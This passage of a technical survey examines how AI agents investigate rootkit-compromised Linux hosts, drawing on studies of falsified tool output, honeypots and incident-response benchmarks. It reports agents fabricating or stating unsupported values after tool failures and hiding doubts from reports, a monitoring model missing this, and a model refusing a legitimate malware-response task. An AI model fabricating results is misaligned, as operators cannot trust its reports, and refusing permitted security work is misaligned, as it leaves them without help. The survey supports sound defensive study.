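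On questions that require facts from several pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct search results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 when searches returned text from the wrong pages. The score measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 under the same conditions. In a smaller trial with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B answered 83% of questions correctly with correct results, 52% with no results and 14% with false ones. These models are old, and the drop may differ in size for current ones, but the experiment shows that an agent can do worse with false tool output than with no tool output.

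How long the false results lasted made a large difference. When only the early search results were misleading, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1 after correct ones followed. GPT-4o coped well with one false result at the start but failed when the false results continued. A rootkit is more like the second case, since its filter applies every time a program requests the list. The recovery suggests that one good source can still correct an investigation that started badly, if the agent reaches it before writing its conclusion.

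Zhang and colleagues also found that instructions to be sceptical brought only modest gains. An agent that rejected the misleading evidence had to rely on what it already knew, so it improved only if that knowledge was good. A model may know the answer to a factual question from training, but it has no such knowledge of which programs are running on a particular server. An agent that rightly rejects the output of ps should therefore report that it could not determine the answer, and many agents do not do so unprompted.

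### Invented values after a tool fails

Two studies from 2026 measured what agents do when a tool fails to supply the information they need. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used an environment close to the one in this investigation, with real files, real permission errors and a restricted shell. The researchers introduced nine types of fault into 30 tasks and ran four agents 2,100 times. Depending on the model, 19% to 68% of runs ended with the correct answer, and 6% to 26% ended in a fabrication, where the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The rest ended in an honest failure.

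The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data but the result looked complete, they fabricated in 38.3%. In one such run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the partial-data runs the fault changed nothing in the data.

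This is the closest available result to the case of a missing process. The agent calculated correctly from the data it received but wrongly assumed the data was complete, which Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

Common safeguards performed worst when tools returned partial data. An instruction never to invent values reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. A second, stronger model that monitored the agent reduced the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate with partial data only to 32.1%. Errors triggered the monitor, and partial data produces none, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The monitor also checked whether the values in an answer appeared in, or followed from, the tools' output.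 An answer based on half the rows passes that check, as would a report that process 4242 is absent if ps had omitted it.

Reasoning before acting did help. When the researchers removed it, fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52%.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model responds after a tool fails. The researchers forced a model to call a tool that never returned a usable answer. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value without support or refused for an invented reason, such as a policy that didn't exist. With a typical business prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly in 14.10% of 688 cases.

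Nearly all the variation came from one factor. If the return carried the status "error", the dishonest share was 0.0%. If it carried the status "ok" but the value was unusable, the share depended on what the model saw:

| Return marked as successful | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Value replaced by a redaction mark | 45.3% |
| Value replaced by garbled characters | 23.3% |
| Value out of date | 18.6% |
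| Needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Truncation looks almost harmless in this benchmark, but Kaynar and colleagues found it the most dangerous fault. The experiments used different models and measures, but the results probably differ mainly because the data was truncated differently. In this benchmark, the text stopped before the one value the model needed, so the gap was obvious. In the sales table, the remaining rows looked like a smaller but complete table. A rootkit that filters a process list also leaves output that looks complete.

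Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses to visible failures from 14.10% to 0.87% by adding an instruction that the model must begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or FAILED. The same instruction also reduced dishonest responses under the standard prompts of three widely used agent frameworks. None of the nine frameworks they examined included instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails. The researchers attribute the reduction to giving the model a permitted alternative to answering.

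To apply both findings, an operator should have the harness mark timeouts, truncated output and failed commands as errors, and have the prompt require a status line. These measures don't help against a rootkit that filters the output of ps. The command still finishes normally and prints a well-formed list, so the harness has no error to mark and the model has no reason to write FAILED.

A forged error may even work against the intruder. If the rootkit answers a request for `/opt/cache` with "Permission denied", the permission results above suggest that the agent will usually report that it could not look there, and an operator can then investigate. An empty directory listing gives less reason for suspicion. When Kaynar and colleagues varied only the content of a fault, agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit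 denial.

### Agents inside decoy systems

The experiments so far falsified the output of only one call or one tool. In a honeypot, the defender controls the whole system the agent sees, as an intruder with kernel rights does on a compromised host. Here the agent is the attacker and the defender supplies the false output, but the agent still has to work out whether its surroundings are real.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested attacking agents on 16 web services simulated by language models. The researchers told the agents that they might be facing a honeypot and could report one and stop, but on average the agents did so in only 24% of runs. They identified cruder decoys with fixed replies far more often. One agent, Gemini CLI, also reported real services as honeypots at a high rate, so its correct reports were weak evidence that it could tell the two apart. Detection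 rose to 45% when the researchers instructed the simulated service to persuade the agent that it could not be hacked, instead of simply behaving normally.

Preparing an agent to expect deception can change how it responds to false output. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) did this with a penetration-testing agent, which looks for weaknesses as an attacker would. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the agent correctly identified open-source honeypots, or decoy systems, in 97% of cases with a prompt describing their characteristics and in 19% without one. The gain applies to decoys that resemble known ones. An investigating agent could receive similar notes on known rootkits, but they would be less useful against a rootkit that the intruder had just written.

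Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate decoy in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. Their system redirected each attacker it detected to an isolated copy of the target, with fake passwords and keys planted along the way. One attacker was ARTEX, a framework of cooperating agents that intruders have used in real break-ins. ARTEX broke into the copy in 61 of 120 tasks and never compromised the real target. The copy was a working application, so most of what ARTEX observed there was accurate, but it described the wrong machine. An agent whose shell starts in a separate namespace is in a similar position.

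ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it labelled another item a decoy. It recorded a planted secret but questioned it in only seven other runs. Claude Opus 4.8, the other attacker, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Both had instructions to distrust convenient shortcuts, but Opus 4.8 also had examples of what to suspect and a request to note any decoys. The difference may come as much from the instructions or the surrounding software as from the model itself.

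Roh and colleagues link these reports to an earlier study, *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026) by Prinos, Brush and Denton, which they cite as finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognized. The three researchers' company, Horizon3.ai, published the study's main figures in *Hacking the Hackers* (July 2026). Twenty-one models examined 174 written samples, such as file listings and web traffic, and marked the parts they would attack. They chose planted traps in 78.5% of cases, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still chose that trap 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognized traps in 98% of its reasoning and still chose 73% of them.

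These numbers need some caution because the models filled in a questionnaire and did not operate live systems, so choosing a suspected trap had no consequences. Some wrote that an item might be a honeypot but was worth probing, which means they took a gamble and were not necessarily fooled. The authors also revised the study on 23 October, three months after the company's summary, so the figures may have changed. Still, the gap between recognition and action matches what Yang and colleagues saw in their models' reasoning.

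Agents do not act on every decoy. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model ignored all the decoys placed beside its route, because a real password-like key was available and it had no need to explore. That result comes from one run in each of two conditions. When Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a false one in the same place, another small model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. In a separate trial, a legitimate agent that already held the correct key also used the decoy. These results are unfavourable for an agent investigating a compromised host, because it has to list the processes and so will read the false output of `ps`.

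Two opposing differences limit the comparison between honeypots and rootkits. A honeypot has to imitate an entire service and could make a mistake in any reply, whereas a rootkit keeps the real system and removes a few lines of its output, which gives the agent less to notice. But an attacking agent is looking for a weakness, so it has a reason to believe in one. An investigating agent can be told at the start that the host is probably compromised, which may make it more suspicious than the attackers in these tests.

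### A missing process contradicts nothing

A well-informed model could have disputed nearly all the planted errors in Yang and colleagues' main experiment, by remembering who the chancellor was or redoing the calculation. Their results show that this knowledge offers some protection. Agents adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, and more often for research papers published after the models' training than for earlier ones. No model learned in training which processes are running on a given server at a given moment, and the answer changes by the second. The adoption rates above are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a plausible false value about a host, such as the 0% GPU use reported by SANSAR's altered NVIDIA library.

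When a rootkit omits an entry from a tool's output, the agent sees nothing to dispute. Suppose 212 processes are running and the rootkit hides the miner. The agent receives a well-formed list of 211 processes, identical to the list from a clean server that runs only those 211. As the first section showed, identical text gives the model identical probabilities for its next output. It also gives the model the same internal state. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read that state and separate correct from false arithmetic returns, and the classifiers were almost perfect. They could work because the false number differed from the one the problem called for, but they could not distinguish two identical process lists.

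The adoption rate is also a poor measure here. An agent that writes "ps lists no miner" has reported the output accurately. Its mistake comes in the next step, if it writes that no miner is running. The size of the mistake depends on how likely concealment was to begin with. Suppose that, before anyone runs ps, the evidence makes it 50% likely that the server has no miner, 30% likely that it has a visible one and 20% likely that it has a hidden one. If ps then shows no miner, and would have shown a visible one, the 30% drops out. The remaining probabilities are:

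- no miner: 50 / (50 + 20) = 71%
- hidden miner: 20 / (50 + 20) = 29%

The clean list rules out one possibility, which makes it more likely that the server is clean but also raises the chance of a hidden miner from 20% to 29%. Running ps ten more times changes neither probability if each run passes through the same filter.

Sometimes the intruder leaves a trace that would change these predictions, such as the connection that ss lists without an owning process. The agent then has two tool outputs that disagree, and none of the studies above measured how agents handle that case on a live host. They do suggest that the agent may fail by accepting the first harmless explanation, such as missing permissions, or by discussing the discrepancy in its reasoning but leaving it out of its report.

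The table shows what the evidence suggests for different kinds of false output in the running example. The last column is a forecast, not a measured result.

| False output on the host | What could alert the agent | Nearest measured result | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Permission denied" for /opt/cache | The error message | Honest failure in 78.1% of runs | Reports that it could not look |
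| A garbled or redacted field in ps | The visible gap | 23.3% to 45.3% dishonest responses; 0.87% across all failure types with a status line | Reports the gap if the prompt requires a status line |
| An absurd value, such as a kernel version that never existed | General knowledge | 12.6% to 36.9% adoption of unrelated or invented search answers | Usually rejects it |
| A plausible value, such as 0% GPU use | A second reading from another source | 68.0% adoption of plausible search answers | Usually repeats it as fact |
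| Process 4242 missing from a complete-looking list | Only another observation | 38.3% fabrication with partial data | Treats the list as complete |

Stronger models will probably accept fewer false values when they can contradict them. In the search test, the four frontier models adopted false answers less often than the original 14 models did on average. When the output omits a process, a stronger model can do better only by looking for evidence that the intruder did not falsify. Until the agent finds some, it should report that ps listed no miner but that one may be hidden.

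## How well agents find concealed malware in undistorted evidence

An agent can miss an intruder even when no rootkit has falsified what it reads. It may never open the right file, or it may open the file and misjudge it. These reasoning errors need a different remedy from the falsified evidence discussed in the previous section. Researchers can measure them by giving agents unaltered evidence and counting what they miss.

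### Why a snapshot shows what a rootkit hides

A disk snapshot is a copy of everything stored on a disk at one moment. Suppose the intruder in the running example hides the miner with a preloaded library like LinkPro's and names that library in `/etc/ld.so.preload`, which lists the libraries the loader must load first. On the live host, the library hides both the miner's file and `ld.so.preload`. A snapshot still includes both files, because the library doesn't change the stored data.

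Suppose an operator attaches a snapshot of that disk to a clean machine at `/evidence`, and the agent runs the clean machine's own `ls` on `/evidence/opt/cache`. The loader reads the clean machine's `/etc/ld.so.preload`, so it never loads the intruder's library, and the miner's file appears in the listing. The intruder's `ld.so.preload` is now an ordinary text file that contains the malicious library's path. A malicious kernel module on the snapshot is also inactive, because the clean machine's kernel hasn't loaded it.

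The agent loses this advantage if it uses `chroot` to make `/evidence` the root of the file system and then runs the programs stored there. The loader would read the intruder's `ld.so.preload` and load the library again. An agent should examine the snapshot's programs as data and never run them.

A snapshot contains no running processes or open connections, so process 4242 is absent from it whether or not a rootkit was hiding it. The intruder may also have deleted or edited files before anyone made the copy. If the operator made the copy through a kernel the intruder controlled, that kernel could have falsified the data.

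### Ten compromised hosts

The largest test on this kind of evidence is *SecRespond*, which researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published in July 2026. They built ten hosts, eight running Linux and two Windows Server, and broke into each one over a network. They chose the mix of attacks after studying records from 372 real compromised cloud hosts. Each agent received the snapshot, the alerts and the results of the security software's automatic scans. It then had to write up the intrusion and propose how to repair the host.

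The researchers arranged the attacks so that 30% to 40% of the intruder's actions set off alerts, and the rest left only silent changes to files and settings. The intruders also cleared the login records on one host and forged the miner's timestamp on another. The snapshots therefore gave an incomplete history, but they were undistorted in the sense that nothing falsified the agent's reading of them.

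Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, such as finding a particular malicious file. An agent could earn three points for detection: one for reporting the problem, one for citing evidence and one for linking it to the right cause. It could earn two more for planning, one for a correct repair and one for a complete repair. The researchers tested 23 models, all in the OpenCode harness.

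Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall scores, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. No model detected and repaired everything on any of the ten hosts. The table breaks down the detection scores. A persistence mechanism is a change that brings the malware back after a restart or clean-up, such as a scheduled task or an entry in `ld.so.preload`.

| What the agent had to find | Average of 23 models | Best model | Conventional scanner |
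|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files, processes and network addresses | 75.4% | 88.4% | 43.6% |
| Persistence mechanisms | 58.8% | 79.0% | 2.1% |
| Insecure settings | 69.1% | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Software vulnerabilities | 63.3% | 86.7% | 50.0% |

The scanner is a commercial product that inspects a disk image without installing anything on the host. It checks files against known malware and settings against fixed rules, which explains its 2.1% on persistence, because a scheduled task that starts a miner may match no known signature. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they also had the alerts and the scanner had only the disk. Even so, an operator who now relies on such a scanner would learn much more about persistence from an agent.

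Every model scored lower on planning repairs than on detection. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. The agents usually proposed a sensible first step, such as stopping the miner, but left out later ones, such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the repair had worked. The average planning score for persistence mechanisms was 36.7%. On a host with a rootkit, an operator who followed an incomplete plan could remove the miner but leave the library that had concealed it.

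### Traces with and without an alert

On one host, an intruder guessed the root password over SSH (the usual protocol for remote login) and made the miner persistent in several ways, including a scheduled task and a line in `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a user opens a shell. Both are stored in short text files that any agent can read. An alert mentioned the scheduled task, and all 23 models earned full detection marks for it. No alert mentioned the change to `.bashrc`, and only eight models found it, while the other 15 scored zero.

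The alert may not explain the whole difference, since investigators routinely check scheduled tasks. But the same pattern appears on a checkpoint for searching the whole machine for persistence. Almost every model scored near zero on it, both on this host and on one running Docker, a system for managing containers. The agents followed the leads from an alert and stopped when those ran out, even though their instructions had told them that the server was compromised.

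Agents can find changes that triggered no alert when those changes are closely linked to the intrusion. On a host that an intruder entered through an unprotected Redis database, the only two alerts concerned a remote shell and its connection. Most models still found the malicious start-up service and the login key the intruder had planted. They more often missed problems with no direct link to the database, such as a rule that let too many users act as root.

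The judges gave credit only for what appeared in the written reports, so an agent that noticed the line in `.bashrc` but didn't mention it would have scored zero, the same as an agent that never opened the file. This is the right measure for an operator who reads only the report, but a low score could result from either a poor search or the habit, described in the previous section, of leaving doubts out of the final answer.

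### The two hosts with preloaded libraries

Two of the ten hosts are especially relevant here because their intruders used preloaded libraries. On the first, the intruder broke in through Next.js, a web application framework, and gained root. They then placed a library, `.libnode_helper.so`, among the system's own libraries and listed it in `/etc/ld.so.preload`. Six alerts covered the miner, its connection and several other traces, but none covered the library.

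Only a few models, including GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, found this rootkit. Most models investigated the web application closely and paid little attention to the rest of the host. Yet the evidence was one short file in a well-known place, and many Linux systems don't have that file, so its presence alone is worth investigating. The benchmark had only one checkpoint for `ld.so.preload`, so this result does not establish a general detection rate.

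On the second host, the intruder entered through Jenkins, a server that automates software builds, and loaded a library by setting an environment variable in `/etc/environment`. Four of the 23 models earned full detection marks: GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Plus. Five earned partial credit, and 14 scored zero. Claude Opus 4.7, the overall leader, averaged 0.33 points out of three.

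A model's overall score was a poor predictor of whether it found the preloaded library. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-lowest detection score in the test, at 54.8%, but it found the library, which Opus 4.7 missed. GPT-5.4 Pro also found the library but earned no detection marks for the mining process, even though an alert had pointed it out. These differences may partly reflect chance in which files each agent opened. An operator who needs to know whether a library is preloaded should have a script read both files on every host and give the agent their contents.

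### What a written routine changed

If agents miss persistence because they don't search widely, telling them to search more widely should help. The researchers tested this with a written guide based on the practice of a professional incident-response team. The guide described how experts investigate threats and organize repairs, but contained no file paths, expected findings or other answers from the ten hosts.

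With the guide, Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning score for them from 49% to 75%. GPT-5.4's planning score on the host with the guessed password rose from 26% to 83%. The models and the evidence were unchanged, so a large part of the original shortfall must have come from how the agents investigated.

However, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one host and by 11 on another when the model used the guide. The researchers suggest that these hosts held traces outside the guide's categories, and that the model stopped searching once it had covered those categories. An operator could reduce this risk by requiring the agent to complete the guide and then continue with an open-ended search.

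### How far to trust the scores

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded the reports. All three were also among the models tested, but the researchers found no judge that gave noticeably higher scores to its own developer's models. Any two judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of checkpoints. A human expert graded a sample covering 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores, and the average difference between the expert's scores and the judges' was 0.15 points. The grading is probably reliable enough to support the large gaps described above, but not to rank models that are one or two points apart.

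Claude Opus 4.7's lead also needs qualifying because its average excludes one host, which was infected by a worm that spread through npm packages. The model refused every attempt on that host on safety grounds and produced no report. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its detection score from 79.0% to 71.1%, behind seven other models, and its planning score from 65.7% to 59.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the same case and scored 81.5% for detection. A refusal during a real incident wastes time, so an operator should have a second model ready and try both on a sample of malware beforehand.

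Developers have released stronger models since the test, including Claude Opus 4.8. These would probably score higher overall, but improvement on concealed persistence is less certain. Across three versions of Claude Opus, overall detection rose from 69.5% to 78.2% and then 79.0%, while detection of persistence rose from 56.9% to 72.1% and then fell to 67.8%. The last figure excludes the worm-infected host, so the drop may not be real, but it is still a reason to test new models on persistence separately.

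### Intact logs and false alarms

SecRespond agents had to search an entire disk. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, June 2026) tests models with most of that search removed. Its benchmark, AuditBench, uses audit logs, which record actions such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection. The researchers selected a stretch of log around each event and gave it to the model in pieces, so the models did not choose commands or decide where to look.

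The benchmark has 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some with only normal activity. Nine contain a persistence mechanism. The table combines the results for those nine with the false reports of persistence from those scenarios and 15 harmless ones. The logs used a condensed format that lists each action as a link between two objects, such as a process and a file.

| Model | Persistence mechanisms found, out of 9 | False reports |
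|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 18 |

These models are older than most in SecRespond, and with nine cases, one more success changes the detection rate by 11 points. Still, the table shows that some models missed persistence even when the relevant lines were in their input. Gemini 2.5 Pro found almost everything, but an analyst would have had to check 50 reports to confirm eight, and SecRespond's scores largely leave out that work.

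False alarms were even more common when the task was only to decide whether a log excerpt showed an attack. On data from a large public collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless excerpts as malicious, while GPT-5 flagged 12. A model that raises false alarms as often as Gemini did would wrongly report a rootkit on many clean servers, so any test of an agent on compromised hosts needs to include clean hosts as well.

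Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of programs, scripts or tasks. For example, several models flagged a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as an apparent attempt to destroy evidence, although it was part of the normal activity in the data.

This reliance on names could also help an intruder, who chooses what to call the malware. SANSAR's kernel module, for example, has a name that suggests temperature control. In *SecRespond*, models did badly on the worm's persistence mechanisms, which included a service disguised as routine maintenance for npm. An agent should judge a service by the program it starts, where that program came from and what it does, and treat the name as weak evidence either way.

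More specific instructions reduced the false alarms. A revised prompt described typical attacker behaviour in more detail and listed harmless activity to ignore. It raised GPT-5 mini's score on persistence from 0.12 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 means the model found every case and made no false reports. The gain may be smaller on new data, because the researchers revised the prompts after studying errors on some of the same scenarios.

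The format of the logs also affected results, differently for each model. On the scenarios available in both formats, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five persistence mechanisms in the original logs and made no false reports. In the condensed logs, it found four and made eight false reports. GPT-5 mini did better with the condensed logs, finding four mechanisms instead of two. An operator should therefore test a model on the log format it will receive.

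False reports rarely overlapped between models. Across all the tasks, 350 came from only one or two models, and 19 came from four or more. A second model could filter out many of the first one's false alarms. But requiring two models to agree would also discard some true findings, such as the preloaded library on the Jenkins host, so an operator should first check the findings that models agree on and then check the rest.

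### Models reading memory images

The list of processes running at a given moment is in memory, not on disk or in logs. Investigators can recover it from a memory image, a copy of the machine's memory, with a program such as Volatility. Volatility outputs long tables that take expertise to interpret. Sanna, Maiorca and Giacinto (2026) used general-purpose language models to interpret this output in *An Explainable Memory Forensics Approach for Malware Analysis*.

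Sanna and colleagues ran real malware in isolated Windows and Android environments and copied the memory while the malware was active. For Windows, they made the copy from outside the virtual machine, so the malware could not interfere. The models received Volatility's tables and text extracted from the memory, and had to explain this material, classify the program and list signs of an intrusion, such as suspicious network addresses. The researchers report that in some cases the models extracted more of these signs than existing tools did.

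This is encouraging for an operator who lacks a memory specialist, but it is weak evidence about hidden processes on Linux servers. The Windows samples were ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, and the Android samples were fake apps and programs that install other malware. The researchers did not choose the samples for their ability to hide processes, and they excluded malware that refuses to run when it detects an analysis environment. A longer list of suspicious signs is also useful only if most entries are correct, and the false alarms in the log tests are a reason to check that first.

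Finding a hidden process is harder than explaining a table. If one table lists the processes in the kernel's list and another lists the process records found by searching the whole memory image, process 4242 may appear only in the second. The model then has to compare the tables, notice the extra entry and rule out harmless causes, such as a process that has recently ended. Ordinary software can reliably compare the tables and pass only the differences to the model, which would then have to interpret a short list instead of noticing one missing line among hundreds.

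### Perception limits and reasoning limits

Both kinds of failure reduce the share of an intruder's traces that the agent reports. If the agent's evidence contains a share v of the traces, and the agent finds and reports a share r of those, then it reports a share v × r of all the traces.

Suppose a rootkit hides half of the persistence mechanisms on a live host, so v = 0.5, and the agent reports 60% of those it can see, so r = 0.6. The agent therefore reports 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the total. A perfect reasoner would report 50% from the same evidence, while the original agent would report 60% from complete evidence. The 0.6 is close to the average persistence score in *SecRespond*, but that score includes partial credit, so the example is only illustrative. It also assumes that hidden traces are no harder to recognize than visible ones once they are in the evidence.

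Improving either factor alone soon reaches a limit. A snapshot or another outside source raises v, and a good checklist raises r. Even with better evidence, an agent that only follows alerts will still miss many implants, as the ten hosts show. If the operator improves only the agent, it will still get a false process list from a compromised kernel.

The operator can also work out which limit caused a failure. If an agent misses an implant on a live host, the operator can give it a snapshot of the same disk. If the agent then finds the implant, the live evidence was probably distorted, though a second run may also differ by chance. If it misses the implant again, the operator can show it the implant's file directly. If the agent recognizes the implant then, it needs a better search routine. If it still calls the file harmless, it needs better guidance on what the file means, or a stronger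 model.

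## Checking a suspect host from the inside

Without outside help, an agent on a live host can look for a hidden process only by comparing the results of commands that should agree. The more thoroughly the intruder has falsified what the host reports, the less likely the agent is to find the process. If the falsification is complete, the agent cannot find it.

### When no command can help

The argument for this limit extends the earlier point about a single process list to a whole investigation. It has three premises:

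1. The agent learns about the host only from the text that its commands return.
2. Whatever commands the agent runs, in whatever order, the compromised host returns the same text as a clean one.
3. The probabilities of the model's next output depend only on the text in its context.

Before the first command, the context is the same on both hosts, so by premise 3 the agent is as likely to choose any given command on one host as on the other. By premise 2 the replies match, so the contexts are still identical before the second command. The same argument applies to each later command and then to the report, so P(R | compromised) = P(R | clean) for every possible report R. If the agent reports a rootkit on 90% of such compromised hosts, it also reports one on 90% of the clean ones.

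Process numbers and times vary on real machines, so a realistic version of premise 2 requires only that each reply be equally likely from either host. The conclusion still follows.

A cleverer model would gain nothing by choosing better commands while premise 2 holds, because that premise covers every command.

In practice, the premise of complete concealment is usually false, because the intruder has to anticipate every way of checking every fact. LinkPro's library, for example, hid a port from netstat but left it visible in ss. A more capable model is more likely to find such a gap, so the objection holds for most real rootkits and fails only when concealment is complete.

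### Comparing two routes to one fact

Cross-view comparison means getting the same information in two ways and treating any difference as a sign of concealment. Microsoft's *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* describes comparing a high-level scan with a low-level one, or a scan from inside the machine with one from outside. Neither form needs a list of known rootkits, because hiding creates the difference. An earlier report, *Strider GhostBuster*, on the same tool, concluded that "the best way to hide is not trying to hide." A cryptocurrency miner that only takes the name of a kernel thread appears in both views, so this method doesn't flag it.

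The checks below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, by how many of the techniques in the miner example they can expose. The last ones also produce the most false alarms.

### Program files and static tools

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the hash of the host's ps differs from that of the distribution's genuine file, someone has changed the program. *Trace of the Times* (Landauer, Alton and colleagues, 2025) calls replacing programs an outdated way to hide because comparing hashes exposes it so easily. The genuine file's hash should come from another machine, since an intruder with root rights can edit the host's own records.

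A matching hash does not prove that a file is unmodified, because the hashing program reads the file through the host's libraries and kernel, and a rootkit can falsify what it reads. *Linux Rootkit Detection* (Bengen, 2026) describes rootkits that remove the text between two markers whenever a program reads a file, which can conceal the lines of a start-up script that load the rootkit. This filter fails if a program reads the file in very small pieces or maps it into memory. The number of bytes read may also fall short of the file's stated size. An agent can check start-up scripts in all three ways in a few seconds.

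An agent can bring its own programs instead of checking the host's. One option is a static build of BusyBox, a single program that contains compact versions of many commands, including ls, netstat and a shell. Sandfly Security's *Linux Medusa Rootkit Detection and De-Cloaking* (2025) describes running BusyBox on a Debian host infected with Medusa, a rootkit that works through a preloaded library. BusyBox showed a directory under `/lib` that the host's ordinary ls omitted.

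Sandfly also told its AI assistant that the company's scanner had found directories that ls did not show, and the assistant concluded that a preloaded library was the likely cause. This is one demonstration by the product's vendor, but it suggests that a model can interpret a discrepancy when someone points it out.

Installing BusyBox through the host's package manager can overwrite deleted files that an investigator might want to recover. Sandfly suggests mounting it from elsewhere or copying it to `/dev/shm`, a directory held in memory.

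LinIR, a tool for collecting evidence on Linux and macOS, applies the same idea to a whole investigation. *Can You Trust ps, netstat, and ss on a Compromised Linux Host?*, Black & White Path's summary of the project, describes LinIR as a single static Go program that runs none of the host's commands. It reads process details and connections from files under /proc, then uses each process's open files to match connections to the process that owns them. It also reads scheduled tasks and service definitions directly from disk.

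LinIR scores its findings by fixed rules. A program running from `/tmp` adds 10 points, and a match with a malware signature adds 20. If its checks give reason to distrust the host, LinIR lowers its stated confidence and records integrity flags. The agent then receives a warning with the evidence, which plain `ps` does not provide.

LinIR does not trust the host's commands, but it still relies on the host's kernel. The rootkit from the Arch attack filters both directory listings and the connection files under /proc/net, so LinIR could miss both the miner and its connection. LinIR also halves a score when the parent process is named apt-get, Debian's package tool, and an intruder can give a process that name.

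### Reading and probing /proc

A program that reads /proc directly avoids relying on a ps binary that may have been tampered with, but it still uses the getdents system call to list the directory. *Root kit discovery with behavior based anomaly detection*, a thesis on Linux rootkits, describes getdents as the only interface through which the kernel lists files and processes to user space. Most kernel rootkits alter getdents for that reason.

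A filter that hides a process from listings may not affect other requests about it, so an agent can try process numbers one at a time. A program can test every number, since Linux allows at most 4,194,304. For each one, it can try to open the directory under /proc or make a system call that takes a process number, such as getpriority. Bengen lists 14 such calls. If the attempt succeeds or returns a permissions error, something with that number exists.

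The tool *unhide*, documented in Debian's manual pages, automates many of these comparisons. It compares ps output with /proc and with the results of system calls, and it can search the whole range of process IDs. A reverse test checks that every process ps lists also appears in /proc and to system calls, in case an intruder has killed a security tool and made ps show a fake one. An agent that needs to know whether the host's monitoring is still running should use that test.

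False alarms are common. According to its manual, unhide's comparison of process counts may be wrong on kernels newer than 2.6.33, which includes every current one. An agent that writes its own search can also mistake threads for hidden processes. Linux will open `/proc/<number>` for a thread's number but leaves it out of a listing of /proc, so a simple search would find hundreds of "hidden processes" on a busy clean server. The agent can exclude threads by reading the Tgid field in each status file, which matches the number only for a process's main thread. It should also repeat the test, because a process can start or end between two readings.

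Bengen's own tool, rk-expose, has 5 ways of listing processes and 15 ways of testing process numbers. One of the newer methods starts from processes 1 and 2 and follows the kernel's lists of child processes. Another shrinks the buffer that receives a directory listing until each reply holds one entry. A rootkit can't hide that entry just by emptying the reply, because the program would treat an empty reply as the end of the directory. LinkPro's trick of enlarging the previous record should also fail, because the reply contains no previous record. In Bengen's sample output, an ordinary listing omits processes 3273 and 3274, which belong to an eBPF rootkit called Boopkit, but two other methods find them.

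The same approach works for eBPF programs. In *Detection primitives for eBPF rootkits*, Susini and Muir (2026) tested the component that LinkPro uses to hide its programs from bpftool. The component returns the "no more entries" error at the first hidden program, so the list stops there and also omits every program with a higher number. A request for one of those programs by number still succeeds. Susini and Muir also found that the Arch rootkit kills any debugger that tries to attach to a hidden process. If an agent sees `strace` die without explanation on one process but work on others, the discrepancy is worth reporting.

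### Resource use and timing

A hidden miner still uses the processor. The kernel counts total processor time separately from the time it records for each process, so an agent can compare the two. If the processors have been 95% busy for a minute and the listed processes account for only 10%, an unlisted process may be using the rest. Processes that started and ended within that minute, or work by the kernel itself, can also cause a gap.

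This check can catch a miner whose process record the intruder has edited, which a search by number would miss. It fails if the intruder also falsifies the totals, as SANSAR's library did for graphics processors. It also misses an idle backdoor, which creates no load.

A rootkit that filters directory listings also slows them down, and Landauer and colleagues measured the delay. They placed eBPF probes inside the kernel to record when the functions that list a directory start and finish. They built a rootkit that wraps one of those functions and compared timings with and without it. Their detector, trained on 50 batches of timings taken without the rootkit, reached a median F1 score of 98.7%. This score combines the share of rootkit batches that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

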